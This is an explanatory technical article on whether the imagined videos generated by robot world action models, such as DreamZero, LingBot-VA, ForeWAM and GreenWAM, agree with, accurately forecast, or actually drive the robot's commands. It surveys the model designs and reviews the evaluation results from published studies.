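# Do a robot policy's imagined videos show what the robot will do?

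## What an imagined video is, and three things "faithful" can mean

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" into motor commands. Some recent policies also generate a short video of the next second or two, as the robot's own camera might show it. For the cup instruction, the video might show the gripper approaching, the fingers closing and the cup leaving the table. This is called an imagined video because the policy generates it before any of these events have happened. If the video reliably showed what the robot would do next, a person could watch it and spot a bad plan in time to intervene, which is hard to do from a list of joint velocities.

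NVIDIA, which develops policies that imagine video, presents being able to inspect that video as a benefit. Its introduction for developers, *What Is a World Action Model?*, states that "developers can inspect predicted frames to isolate failures". NVIDIA makes a stronger claim in a technical post, which describes the video as what the robot's cameras will see if the robot executes the accompanying actions. But *World Action Models*, a May 2026 survey by Wang, Shi and colleagues, lists as an open problem that the field has no joint metric for causal consistency between imagined futures and executed actions. The survey sorts about a hundred papers, according to The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*.

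The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, since a developer may get some use out of frames that nobody has validated. How useful the frames are depends on what the video has to match: the commands, the world, or the computation that produced the commands. A video can match one of these without matching the others.

### The policy and its outputs

A policy runs in a loop: it receives an observation (the current images and joint readings), produces actions, and receives a new observation once the robot has moved. An action may be a set of joint velocities, a small displacement of the gripper, or a command to open or close it. Large models are too slow to run this loop for every command, so most of them produce an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, often lasting one or two seconds, which the robot executes before querying the policy again. Querying it again is called replanning.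 A model that produces seven chunks a second, roughly the speed The Decoder gives for NVIDIA's DreamZero, needs at least eight commands in each chunk to supply a controller that runs at fifty commands a second. Longer chunks give a slow model more time but leave the robot acting on older information. If someone moves a cup halfway through a chunk, the arm keeps moving towards the cup's old position.

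Four kinds of model are common in this literature, and they differ in their inputs and outputs. In conditional probability notation, $p(a \mid o, l)$ is the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ and language instruction $l$. A future observation, such as the frames of an imagined video, is written $o'$.

| Model | Goes in | Comes out | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | observation, instruction | actions | $p(a \mid o, l)$ |
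| Action-conditioned model | observation, instruction, actions | future frames | $p(o' \mid o, a, l)$ |
| Inverse dynamics model | observation, future frames | actions | $p(a \mid o, o')$ |
| World action model (WAM) | observation, instruction | future frames and actions | $p(o', a \mid o, l)$ |

A VLA maps what the camera shows straight to commands and predicts no images. An action-conditioned model, the usual form of what researchers call a world model, is a simulator that predicts what would follow from the actions it is given. An inverse dynamics model takes a stretch of video and infers the actions that would produce it. A WAM produces both the video and the actions, either inside one network or in a chain of parts. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford framework for building such systems, can chain separately trained parts. One generates a video of a possible future, an inverse dynamics model infers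 the commands for it, and an action-conditioned model then forecasts the result of any commands it receives.

That last row covers models that work very differently, and the name alone doesn't tell you whether the commands depend on the video. *World Action Models*, a separate survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, requires the predicted future to help produce, choose, check or train the action, and excludes models that discard the prediction before it can do so. *From World Models to World Action Models*, a tutorial by Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), uses a looser definition that includes policies that learn to predict video during training but drop the video branch when the robot runs. Shen and colleagues still count GigaWorld-Policy as a WAM, although a mask inside its network stops the future video from influencing the actions.

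A model's prediction may never be turned into a video that someone can watch. These models rarely work on pixels directly. They work on latents, a compressed numerical form of the images, which a fixed decoder can often turn back into a picture. Controlling the robot doesn't require that picture. According to the same NVIDIA page that recommends inspecting predicted frames, the system derives its commands at runtime from a compressed representation "without ever generating full images". The two passages are compatible if a developer chooses to run the decoder as an extra step, which takes extra computing time. If the latent space has no decoder, the developer can't recover a picture from the prediction.

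### Agreement, accuracy and reliance

For example, a policy controlling a robot arm in front of a cup might generate one second of video and a chunk of commands for the same second. In the video, the gripper moves left, closes on the handle and lifts the cup.

*Agreement* means that the video and the commands describe the same robot motion. For example, if the video shows the gripper moving left to the handle, the commands would move it there too. A tester can check this before the robot moves by working out the motion from the commands. *Accuracy* means that the video matches what the camera records when the robot executes the commands, so a tester can measure it only afterward. *Reliance* means that the policy computes the commands from the video, and a different video would have led to different commands. A tester can't tell this from watching the robot, and has to change the video and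 see whether the commands change.

Now suppose the cup is wet, and the policy computes its commands from the camera image while generating the video in a side branch. The video and the commands both bring the gripper to the handle, but the handle slips and the camera records the gripper rising empty. The video agrees with the commands, but it is not accurate and the policy does not rely on it.

Reliance can also hold when the video matches neither the commands nor the outcome. Suppose an inverse dynamics model computes the commands from the video but misjudges depth, so that every reach stops three centimetres short. The video shows a clean grasp, but the commands describe a miss, and the camera records a miss. If a tester swaps in a video of the gripper going to a bowl, the arm still follows the video, moving toward the bowl and stopping short of it. This fault is realistic. NVIDIA acknowledges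 that training on flat video can leave a model with a poor sense of depth, and that robots then overshoot or undershoot even when the predictions look correct.

A video that disagrees with the robot's commands can still be accurate, but only in unusual cases. For example, the commands might drive the gripper three centimetres past the handle, but a low-level safety controller halts the arm on contact, so the recorded frames happen to match the video. Without an outside correction like that, a robot that carries out its commands won't move as the video shows if the two visibly disagree. Disagreement is therefore a sign, available before the robot moves, that the video is likely to be wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the video is right, because a wet handle, a heavy cup or a passer-by can still change what happens.

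A video can agree with a robot's actions even if the actions don't depend on it. For example, a network might have two branches that exchange no information, one generating video and the other generating commands. Both receive the same camera image, which shows a cup on the left, and both learned from the same demonstrations, in which the arm always went to the cup. The first branch generates a video of the gripper going left, and the second generates commands to go left. They will agree across many scenes because the observation determines both outputs. Formally, $p(o', a \mid o, l) = p(o' \mid o, l)\, p(a \mid o, l)$, which means that once the observation $o$ and instruction $l$ are given, the video $o'$ carries no further information about the action $a$.

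Ambiguous scenes expose some of these cases. If a table has two identical cups, one on each side, and each branch independently picks a side at random, the branches will agree only half the time. Consistent agreement over many runs would therefore rule out fully separate branches. It would still not establish reliance, because an earlier layer of the network might pick the side and pass the choice to both outputs. The branches could then disagree out of distribution, that is, in scenes unlike the training data, because they may respond differently to something new. A person who had learned to trust the video on familiar scenes could not tell from the video alone that this had happened.

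NVIDIA's debugging advice depends on these distinctions. The company says inspecting frames helps developers tell world-model problems from action-pipeline problems. If the video shows a bad grasp, the world model explains the robot's failure only if the commands relied on that video. If the video shows a good grasp but the robot misses, the action pipeline may be at fault because the commands departed from the video, or the commands may have matched it perfectly and failed because the cup was wet. Developers have to check the commands as well as the frames to distinguish these cases.

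### Reliance in mathematical form

The most exact statement of reliance comes from work on models that write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer or an action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving policies that do this and distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns what causes the action, while behavioural faithfulness concerns whether the observation, the reasoning and the action are consistent with each other.

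Their policy $\pi$ receives an observation $o$, writes a trace of $K$ steps $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and outputs an action $a$. It is mechanistically faithful if, for every step $k$ and every replacement $z_k'$,

$$p_\pi\big(a \mid do(z_k = z_k'),\, o,\, z_{<k}\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K} \sim p_\pi(\cdot \mid z_k')}\big[\, p_\pi(a \mid z_K) \,\big]$$

The left side is the probability that the policy outputs $a$ after someone has overwritten step $k$ with $z_k'$, leaving the observation $o$ and the earlier steps $z_{<k}$ unchanged. The $do$ marks an intervention. Ordinary conditioning would instead select runs in which the policy wrote $z_k'$ by itself, and those would tend to come from scenes where $z_k'$ was appropriate. On the right side, the policy writes the remaining steps $z_{k+1}$ to $z_K$ starting from the replacement, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the different continuations it might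 write, and $p_\pi(a \mid z_K)$ is the probability of the action given the last step alone. The observation $o$ does not appear on the right side, so information from the camera can reach the action only through the trace.

In Foutter and colleagues' example, the last step of the trace is a manoeuvre, "lane keeping". If we replace that step with "turn right", a faithful policy must produce a trajectory that turns right, and the view of the road must not be able to restore the original plan.

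An imagined video can take the place of the written trace. Treat the whole video $v$ as a single step, so that $K = 1$, and the condition shrinks to

$$p_\pi\big(a \mid do(v = v'),\, o\big) \;=\; p_\pi(a \mid v')$$

for every observation $o$ and every substitute video $v'$. Replace the video of the gripper going to the cup with one of it going to the bowl, leave the camera image alone, and the commands should be those that belong to the bowl video. For the two branches that never exchange anything, the left side equals $p_\pi(a \mid o)$ whatever $v'$ is. The gripper goes to the cup regardless.

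This is a very strict standard for robots. The inverse dynamics models in Zhang and colleagues' tutorial receive the current observation as well as the predicted frames, which makes sense because the commands needed to reach a target depend on where the arm is now. Such a policy violates the equation even though it depends heavily on its video. In the ordinary sense, a policy relies on its video if some change to the video changes the commands, and this reliance comes in degrees. The equation describes the extreme case, in which the camera affects the commands only through the video.

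Behavioural faithfulness is easier to check. Foutter and colleagues take pairs of items from a run, $x$ and $y$, and assign each pair a score $R(x, y)$ of 1 if the two are consistent in meaning and 0 if they are not. The score for the whole run $\tau$ is the product over the set $C$ of pairs they check,

$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(x,\,y) \in C} R(x, y)$$

so that one mismatch brings it to zero. For the driving policies there are five pairs, among them the scene and its description, and the stated justification and the trajectory. For a video two pairs would do: the observation with the video (does it start from the scene that is actually there?) and the video with the commands. The second of these is agreement.

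The paper proves that a mechanistically faithful policy always gets a perfect consistency score if the judge of consistency is flawless. But a policy can also produce consistent traces while computing the action by a path that bypasses them, which makes the traces after-the-fact rationalisations. A failed consistency check is therefore evidence against mechanistic faithfulness, but a passed check doesn't establish what caused the action.

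The "necessary" half depends on each step carrying out what the previous step means, which the paper's proof sketch assumes without argument. The arm that always stops three centimetres short may get all its information through the video, as the equation requires, but its commands still don't match the video. This is possible because the equation restricts where the commands come from but doesn't require the policy to interpret the video correctly. For robots, it is safer to test agreement and reliance separately than to infer either from the other. Accuracy also needs its own test, because neither formula includes what the camera later records.

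Foutter and colleagues give a practical reason for settling for the behavioural condition, even if the mechanistic one is what matters. Verifying the mechanistic condition requires controlled interventions on the policy's traces, which are generally impractical to train against directly, whereas consistency can be scored from existing traces.

### Reading success rates and image scores

Most published results about these models are of two sorts, and neither sort measures agreement or reliance.

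A success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. NVIDIA reports that different pretraining raised a policy's success rate on the RoboLab benchmark from 28.1% to 36.8%, or nearly a third more successes. Success rates are imprecise when there are few attempts. Seven successes in ten tries are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. A success rate also measures only the results of the robot's commands, so a robot can pick up every cup even if its imagined video shows nonsense.

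Image-similarity scores compare generated frames with real ones. The commonest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here MAX is the largest value a pixel can take and MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The result is in decibels. Higher is better, and each increase of ten decibels means the MSE is ten times smaller. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the two images using the internal features of an image-recognition network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing raw pixels does. A lower LPIPS is better. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) uses both metrics to compare predicted frames with real ones.

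PSNR averages error over the whole frame, so a frame can score well even when it is wrong in the small region that decides the task. For example, a generated frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, might be perfect except for a 20 by 20 patch around the fingertips, where it shows closed fingers instead of open ones and every pixel is off by 0.5. Its PSNR is about 28 decibels. A second frame that shows the fingers correctly but is too bright by 0.05 everywhere scores lower, at about 26 decibels.

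Perceptual scores do not solve this problem. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that LPIPS, and a related video score called FVD, can reward realism without testing whether contacts or the effects of actions are correct, and names "action alignment" as the missing measure. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) compares two driving models, Vista and Epona. Vista has better visual fidelity, but Epona does better on every measure of whether the generated scene follows the actions supplied to it. One pair of models cannot show how often the rankings reverse, but it does show that a good visual score is no substitute for a check against the actions. The Decoder reports a finding from the survey by Wang and colleagues that many visually convincing models drop to near-zero success on a benchmark that tests whether a generated video can yield an executable movement.

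Image scores are evidence of accuracy if the real frames come from the robot executing the commands generated with the video. Often the frames come from held-out recordings in which a human operator or another policy controlled the robot. A high score then means that the model predicts the recorded run well, but not necessarily that it predicts what the robot will do when it executes the model's own commands.

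The survey noted the lack of a metric in May, and work has continued since. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026), from October, cites three efforts to diagnose whether generated futures follow the commanded actions. It also notes that the WAMs it considers, whose predicted futures feed into the actions, usually don't use the prediction again once the actions have been generated. The one exception it names is FFDC, which keeps the prediction, compares it with incoming camera images, and replans when the remaining actions no longer look trustworthy.

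## How each design ties the video to the action

A policy can rely on its imagined video only if information from the video can reach the commands. It is often possible to tell from the design whether it can, before the robot has moved. Even if it can, the policy may not rely on the video, because the network may have learned to compute the commands almost entirely from the camera image.

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these models into six patterns by how video and action can influence each other: video then action, action then video, joint generation, two-way exchange, interleaved steps and decoupled prediction. The boundaries are partly conventional. For example, Tang and colleagues class the policy LingBot-VA as interleaved, while NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* lists it under inverse dynamics.

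### Six patterns of influence

Most of these models are transformers, which split video and actions into small pieces and pass information between the pieces through attention. A mask sets which pieces can receive information from which others. *OpenWAM* can produce four of the patterns with the same pretrained video network and training recipe by changing only the mask and the order of generation.

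In the video-then-action order, the model generates the future video and then the actions to match it. UniPi, from 2023, is the clearest example. As NVIDIA describes it, one network generates future frames from the current image and the instruction, and a separate inverse dynamics model infers the actions from consecutive frames. If those frames are the second model's only input, it must rely on the video for all its information about the task.

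*OpenWAM* ties the video to the action more loosely. Its action stage receives the video, but also the current image, earlier frames and actions, the joint readings and the instruction, so the commands could depend mostly on the other inputs. The action stage learns from recorded video and receives generated video only when the robot runs, so its training doesn't prepare it for the errors typical of generated frames.

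An action-then-video design chooses the robot's commands first, then generates a video of what they should produce, so the commands can't depend on the video. Agreement between the video and the robot's behavior is more likely, because the model is trained to show the results of the specific commands it receives.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, describes a network that generates a chunk of commands, the camera images expected at the end of that chunk, and a value, which estimates how well the task will turn out from there. The images show only the end state, which is two seconds ahead on the real two-armed robot, and not the movement leading to it. The network can run in more than one mode. When the robot acts directly, the network generates all three outputs in parallel, and developers can discard the images and the value.

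When the same network plans, it generates several candidate chunks, predicts the end state and value for each, and executes the chunk with the highest value. In the variant that performed best, the value depends only on the predicted end state, so the prediction determines which chunk the robot executes but doesn't affect the commands inside any chunk. The search takes about five seconds per chunk, which is too slow for a scene that changes quickly.

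In joint generation, one network produces the video and the commands at the same time, and each can draw on the unfinished version of the other. DreamZero works this way. In two-way exchange, separate networks produce the video and the commands and exchange information through shared attention. *OpenWAM* pairs a video network of five billion parameters with an action network of two billion. In both designs, the video and the commands can influence each other, so they could agree because the commands followed the video, because the video followed the commands, or because both followed the camera input.

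LingBot-VA, described in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), arranges video and actions in one sequence ordered by time: a compressed frame, the four actions that follow it, the next frame, and so on. Each new stretch of video depends on earlier frames and actions, and the commands for that stretch depend on the new video. Like most video generators, LingBot-VA works by denoising, which means starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To save time, it stops denoising the video 50 or 60% of the way through and derives the commands from the blurry result. Watching the finished video would require running the remaining steps separately.

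LingBot-VA also computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one, so it needs a stand-in for images the camera hasn't recorded yet. When Li and colleagues used the earlier imagined frames for this, the model tended to continue the imagined video and give too little weight to the latest real observation. To correct this, they had the model start from the latest real images, predict what the current commands will produce, and plan the next chunk from that prediction. LingBot-VA therefore generates some frames from which it works out commands and others that it predicts from commands already chosen, and a viewer would need to know which kind they were seeing. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept this correction in LingBot-VA 2.0 (*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, 2026).

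In decoupled prediction, the future video and the future actions exchange no information. *OpenWAM* reports that its decoupled program completed 98.0% of tasks on average across four suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The video-then-action program completed 98.6%, the joint program 97.6% and the action-then-video program 96.8%. On these tasks, which are close to the training data, preventing the video from affecting the robot's commands made little difference to the success rate.

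### One control cycle in DreamZero

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamZero, which was built at NVIDIA from a pretrained video generator with 14 billion parameters. Suppose DreamZero controls a two-armed robot in front of a cup. It has about six seconds of recent camera images stored in latent form, and it receives the instruction and the current joint readings. For the next 1.6 seconds, it has to produce 48 commands (30 per second) and eight video frames (five per second), which compress into two latent frames.

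DreamZero begins with random noise in place of both the video and the commands. During training, the network learned to remove such noise from blends of noise and recorded data:

$$z_t = t\,z_1 + (1-t)\,z_0, \qquad a_t = t\,a_1 + (1-t)\,a_0$$

Here $z_1$ is the latent form of the recorded video, $a_1$ is the recorded commands, and $z_0$ and $a_0$ are random noise. The number $t$ sets the noise level, from pure noise at $t=0$ to clean data at $t=1$. Both formulas use the same $t$, so the video and commands were always equally noisy during training. The network learned to predict the direction from noise to data, which is $z_1 - z_0$ for the video and $a_1 - a_0$ for the commands.

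When the robot runs, with no recording to blend in, the network receives the noisy video and commands together, predicts a direction for each, moves both a small step, and repeats until $t=1$. Halfway through, the video might be a blur in which the gripper already drifts toward the cup. The next updates can adjust the commands to account for that drift and the video to account for the commands. Even the last update to the commands uses a video that is not quite finished. The full schedule has sixteen steps, but DreamZero reuses an earlier prediction whenever successive ones point in nearly the same direction, so the network runs only about four times.

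A filter then smooths the commands, and the robot executes them while the camera records what happens. DreamZero encodes the real images, puts them into its memory and discards the imagined ones, which stops errors from accumulating from one imagined chunk to the next. As a result, an imagined video can influence only the commands generated alongside it. A developer who wants to inspect the video has to save and decode it before the policy discards it.

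Even a saved video may not match the commands that reach the motors. The smoothing filter changes the commands after the video is generated, though probably only slightly. The policy also computes the next chunk of commands while the robot executes the current one, and the controller uses the newest command for each moment, so a new chunk can replace the end of an old one. The end of the older video then shows movements the robot never attempts, even if that video matched its own commands perfectly.

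Ye and colleagues report that the robot usually does what the video shows, even when the video shows a mistake. The design makes this plausible because the video and the action pass through the same network at every step, but it doesn't guarantee that they match.

### Two ways to split one prediction

Ye and colleagues describe DreamZero's joint prediction as video prediction followed by inverse dynamics. With the joint readings $q$ written separately from the images $o$, their equation is

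$$p(o', a \mid o, l, q) = p(o' \mid o, l, q)\; p(a \mid o, o', q)$$

This looks like a description of a system that imagines a future and then works out how to reach it. But the chain rule of probability lets us split any joint distribution in either order, and *OpenWAM* sets the two versions side by side:

$$p(o', a \mid o, l, q) = p(o' \mid o, l, q)\; p(a \mid o, o', l, q) = p(a \mid o, l, q)\; p(o' \mid o, a, l, q)$$

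The middle expression is a video predictor times an inverse dynamics model, and the one on the right is a direct policy times an action-conditioned model. Both describe the same probabilities, so we can't tell from them which calculation the network performs.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a table with two identical cups, a policy's video and commands always go to the same cup, choosing each cup half the time. One system could pick a side for the video and derive the commands from it, while another could pick a side for the commands and derive the video from them. Both systems would have the same joint distribution of videos and commands. But if a tester replaces a left-hand video with a right-hand one, the arm changes direction only in the first system.

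*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves more generally that for every controller that predicts a future and then an action, there is a direct policy that behaves identically in every environment. The direct policy's probability for each action is the controller's probability of that action given each possible future, averaged over the futures. The result also covers models that generate the future and the action in one network. A record of a robot's movements, however long, therefore cannot establish that its commands came from a video.

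Training gives the network a reason to use the video. The future it sees during training is a recording of what actually happened, which usually contains information about the actions that produced it. Yu shows that, for an ideal model, access to this future cannot increase uncertainty about the action. The advantage shrinks when the robot runs, because the policy then has to predict the future itself and may get it wrong.

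The inverse dynamics factor also depends on more than physics. By Bayes' rule, leaving out the instruction and joint readings for brevity,

$$p(a \mid o, o') = \frac{p(a \mid o)\; p(o' \mid o, a)}{\sum_b p(b \mid o)\; p(o' \mid o, b)}$$

where $b$ runs over all the possible actions. The term $p(a \mid o)$ is how often the demonstrators chose that action in that situation. Suppose the video shows a jar being lifted, which happens 90% of the time with a firm grip and 80% of the time with a light one. If demonstrators gripped firmly nine times in ten, the model infers a firm grip with a probability of about 91%. If they used each grip equally often, the figure is about 53%, from exactly the same video. When the frames leave something open, the demonstrators' habits fill it in.

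DreamZero's equation also differs from the exact chain rule because its inverse dynamics factor omits the instruction $l$. This assumes that the instruction adds no information about the commands once the future video is known. The assumption can fail when an instruction changes something the frames don't show. "Hold the jar firmly" and "hold the jar lightly" may produce the same images but need different gripper commands. DreamZero generates six commands for every video frame, so differences in timing can also fall between frames.

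The network that Ye and colleagues train receives the instruction as an input while it denoises both the video and the commands, so the instruction can affect the commands directly. If the assumption held inside the network, the instruction could affect them only through the video, which would make the video more useful to a viewer. LingBot-VA's description also differs from its training, because Li and colleagues leave the instruction out when they define inverse dynamics but include it when they train the action network.

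*OpenWAM* tests how much these other inputs matter by training an inverse dynamics model that receives the current image, the joint readings and the future video, but no instruction or history. It succeeded 25.8% of the time on ten long simulated tasks, compared with 97.8% for a model that also received the instruction and history. Both were trained only on demonstrations. The researchers then added recordings in which the simulator returned to the same starting state and ran different actions, so that one scene led to many futures, and the restricted model's success rate rose to 94.4%. Demonstrations alone had not taught it to turn a video into commands reliably, and the other model had evidently used the instruction and history to compensate.

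In a further test, the researchers adapted only the video predictor to four new tasks and left the inverse dynamics models unchanged. With the same mixed training data, the model without the instruction and history averaged 84.0%, and the model with them averaged 47.0%. Both received their videos from the same predictor, so the extra inputs must have made the second model worse at carrying out what the video showed. The experiment took place in simulation and cannot separate the effects of the instruction and the history, because it removed them together. It is still good evidence that commands can depart from a video even when the model producing them receives the video directly.

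### Finishing the commands before the video

Developers have a reason to weaken the link further, because doing so could make the policy faster. DreamZero takes about 350 milliseconds per chunk with four denoising steps and 150 with one. But Ye and colleagues found that with one step, the ordinary model's average progress on clearing a table fell from 83% to 52%, because it produced clean commands only when the video was clean too, and a single step leaves the video noisy.

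DreamZero-Flash is their remedy. In a last stage of training, they stop using the same noise level for both outputs. The level for the commands still varies evenly between 0 and 1, while the level for the video follows

$$t_{\text{video}} = 1 - \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(7, 1)$$

The Beta distribution produces values of $\eta$ close to 1, so $t_{\text{video}}$ stays close to 0. On average, $t_{\text{video}}$ is 0.125, which makes the training video one part recording to seven parts noise. Fewer than one training example in a hundred has a video that is more than half clean. The network therefore learns to complete the commands while the video is still mostly noise.

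With one step, DreamZero-Flash reached 74% average progress. Each model made ten attempts, and each one-step result has a standard error of about ten points, so the improvement over 52% is likely but not firmly established.

DreamZero-Flash finalizes its commands before the video is finished. If a developer later runs more denoising steps to get a watchable video, the robot's commands cannot have depended on the details those steps add. If the developer holds the commands fixed during the extra steps, the video becomes something like a forecast of what the commands will do. That could be useful, but it is not the plan that produced the commands. If the extra steps don't use the commands at all, the video could show a different motion from the one commanded.

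DreamZero-Flash may still act on a forecast. As the network processes the noisy video, its internal states may already represent roughly where the gripper and cup will go, and the commands can draw on those states. But a clear video generated afterwards could misrepresent that forecast.

### Futures that nobody renders

Other designs don't generate a video. *Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ForeWAM, which is built on the idea that a policy can use a prediction without turning it into a picture. ForeWAM passes the current image and several future positions filled with random noise through its video network once. It stores the network's internal states at the current and future positions, and the action network uses these states at every step as it generates the commands. ForeWAM never denoises the future positions, so they never become frames.

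Huang and colleagues tested the idea on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that changes camera angles, lighting, layouts and other conditions. A policy with access to the future positions succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 53.6% for a matched policy without access. They also trained the video network to summarise the change between the current image and a later one, a signal closely related to the robot's actions. With this training, the success rate was 54.8% without access to the future positions and 76.7% with access. The states at those positions evidently help, although some of the benefit may come from the extra computation they provide rather than from a forecast.

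ForeWAM's commands come from the video network's first pass over noise, so the robot may rely heavily on a predicted future without producing a video that a person can watch. Someone could run the network to completion and decode a video, but the commands would not have come from it. NVIDIA describes related cases. Video Prediction Policy and mimic-video can pass intermediate features from a video model to the action network without finishing the frames. Being-H0.7 learns compact codes for the future from recorded video, and at run time it predicts those codes instead of images.

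### What each design settles in advance

In the table, "built in" means the wiring enforces a property, "encouraged" means training favours it without enforcing it, and "absent" means nothing in the design produces it. No design builds in accuracy, because the wiring inside a policy cannot prevent physical events such as a wet cup slipping.

| Design | What can influence what | Agreement | Accuracy | Reliance |
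|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video then action, with frames as the only input to the action stage (UniPi) | Video influences commands | Encouraged | Encouraged | Built in |
| Video then action, with camera, history and instruction also available | Video and the other inputs influence commands | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Joint generation (DreamZero) or two-way exchange | Unfinished video and unfinished commands influence each other | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged, within one chunk |
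| Interleaved steps (LingBot-VA) | Partly denoised video influences commands, which influence later video | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged for the blurry video, absent for details added later |
| Joint generation with noisy video (DreamZero-Flash) | Mostly noisy video influences commands | Encouraged, but depends on how the video is finished | Encouraged | Absent for the finished video, possible for internal states |
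| Action then video | Commands influence video | Encouraged | Encouraged | Absent |
| Action then video, with a choice between candidate chunks | Commands influence predicted images, which decide the chunk to execute | Encouraged | Encouraged | Built in for the choice of chunk, absent for the commands within it |
| Decoupled prediction | Neither influences the other | Absent, except through shared inputs | Encouraged | Absent |
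| Latent-only future (ForeWAM) | Internal states at future positions influence commands | No video to compare | No video to compare | Encouraged for internal states |

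## Comparing imagined frames with what the camera recorded

To measure accuracy, a tester runs the policy, saves the video it generates for each action chunk, and lines that video up with what the camera records while the robot executes the chunk. This works for any policy whose predictions decode into images.

### When the robot carries out a wrong plan

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero's videos with the robot's actual runs. They report that most failures came from the video rather than the commands. In those failures, DreamZero generated a video of the wrong behaviour, and the robot then did what the video showed.

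In two runs, the robot followed its imagined video even though the video didn't show what the task required. In one, the instruction was to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The video showed the left arm picking up the marker and passing it to the right arm. The robot did the same and drew nothing. In the other, a single-armed robot had to open an oven before doing anything else, but the video showed it picking up the bread first. The robot picked up the bread, reached for the oven with the bread still in its gripper, and got stuck.

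Both videos showed bad plans but largely predicted what the robot did. A person watching the marker video would have known, before the arm moved, that the robot was about to pass the marker from hand to hand. Ye and colleagues call it a video generation error when the video departs from the instruction, but such a video can still match what the camera records.

This is a qualitative observation, and the paper gives no count of failures by cause, although there were many failures. DreamZero made 80 attempts at tasks from its training data, with average progress of 62.2%, and 80 attempts at new tasks, with average progress of 39.5%. Ye and colleagues also adapted DreamZero to a second two-armed robot with about 30 minutes of data and saw the same pattern, but again gave no count.

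A comparison of model sizes fits their account. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the version with 5 billion parameters averaged 21% progress, while the version with 14 billion averaged 50%. They describe the smaller model as prone to visual hallucinations that lead to wrong actions. But the larger model may also be better at producing commands, so the difference in progress may not be due to the video alone.

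The claim that the policy executes whatever the video predicts implies that the robot's commands depend on the video. A match between imagined and recorded frames can't establish that, because a single misreading of the instruction could produce both a video of the robot reaching for the bread and commands that make it do so.

### Familiar scenes and changed scenes

In October 2026, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues quantified this kind of comparison in *GreenWAM*. GreenWAM is a model from Sber's robotics centre. Its policy version uses separate networks for video and commands, which exchange information at every layer. For this test, it controlled a simulated two-armed robot on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks such as stacking blocks.

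The researchers trained the policy on 50 demonstrations of each task, all in clean scenes. They tested it in clean scenes and in randomized ones with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. Under the benchmark's official protocol, it succeeded in 87% of clean attempts and 48% of randomized attempts.

The policy generates 16 commands at a time, about one second of movement, and executes all of them before replanning. At each replanning step, the researchers compared the head-camera frames the policy had predicted with those the simulator rendered after the robot executed the commands. This comparison tests the predicted video's accuracy because the robot executed the same commands that were generated with the video.

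A raw similarity score is hard to interpret because most of the picture doesn't change in one second. Suppose a moving arm changes 4% of the pixels by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that repeats the last frame predicts no motion, yet its mean squared error is only 0.01, which gives a PSNR of 20 decibels. Sidorov and colleagues therefore use the repeated last frame as a baseline and report how much better the policy's prediction scores.

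In successful clean episodes, the median gain was 9.6 decibels, so the squared error was about a ninth of the baseline's. In the example, that would raise the score from 20 to 29.6 decibels. The policy evidently predicts most of the visible motion, but the remaining error can still matter if it is concentrated around the fingertips. The 9.6 decibel figure covers only successful episodes, so it doesn't measure how good the videos are when something goes wrong.

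To include failures, the researchers averaged the prediction error over each episode, this time using LPIPS, and grouped the episodes by error. In clean scenes, the success rate stayed between 86% and 96% for all but the 6% of episodes with the largest errors. In randomized scenes, it fell from 85% in the most accurate group to 27% in the least accurate, which contained a third of the episodes.

Failure may itself make prediction harder. A robot that has knocked over a bottle faces a scene its demonstrations never contained, so its videos may get worse after the mistake. To check whether this explains the link between poor predictions and failure, the researchers measured the error over only the first 100 steps of each episode. Randomized episodes with accurate early predictions still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so the link isn't only a consequence of failure.

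That check doesn't show that inaccurate videos cause failures, because an unfamiliar scene can disrupt the video and the commands separately. When the researchers changed one thing at a time, success fell 12% below the clean level with new background textures and 8% below it with the table 3 centimetres higher or lower.

The grouping also pools all 50 tasks under the same error thresholds. If tasks with a lot of motion are harder both to predict and to complete, they will be concentrated in the worst group, and some of the fall from 85% to 27% will be due to task difficulty.

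### What 40 failures looked like

Sidorov and colleagues also reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures from each setting. In 19 of the 20 failures from the clean setting, the policy correctly predicted the scene that followed, including the failure. Its imagined video showed the robot never releasing a block, stacking blocks in the wrong order, or dropping an object beside its target, and the robot then did the same. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

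The researchers attribute 13 of the 20 failures in randomized scenes to how the policy perceives the changed scene. The 95% interval for that share is about 43% to 82%. In some of the 13, the video departs from what happens. In others, the robot grasps a distractor, an object included only as clutter, and the video correctly shows this. The researchers don't count these cases separately, so 13 is an upper limit on the number of inaccurate videos in that group.

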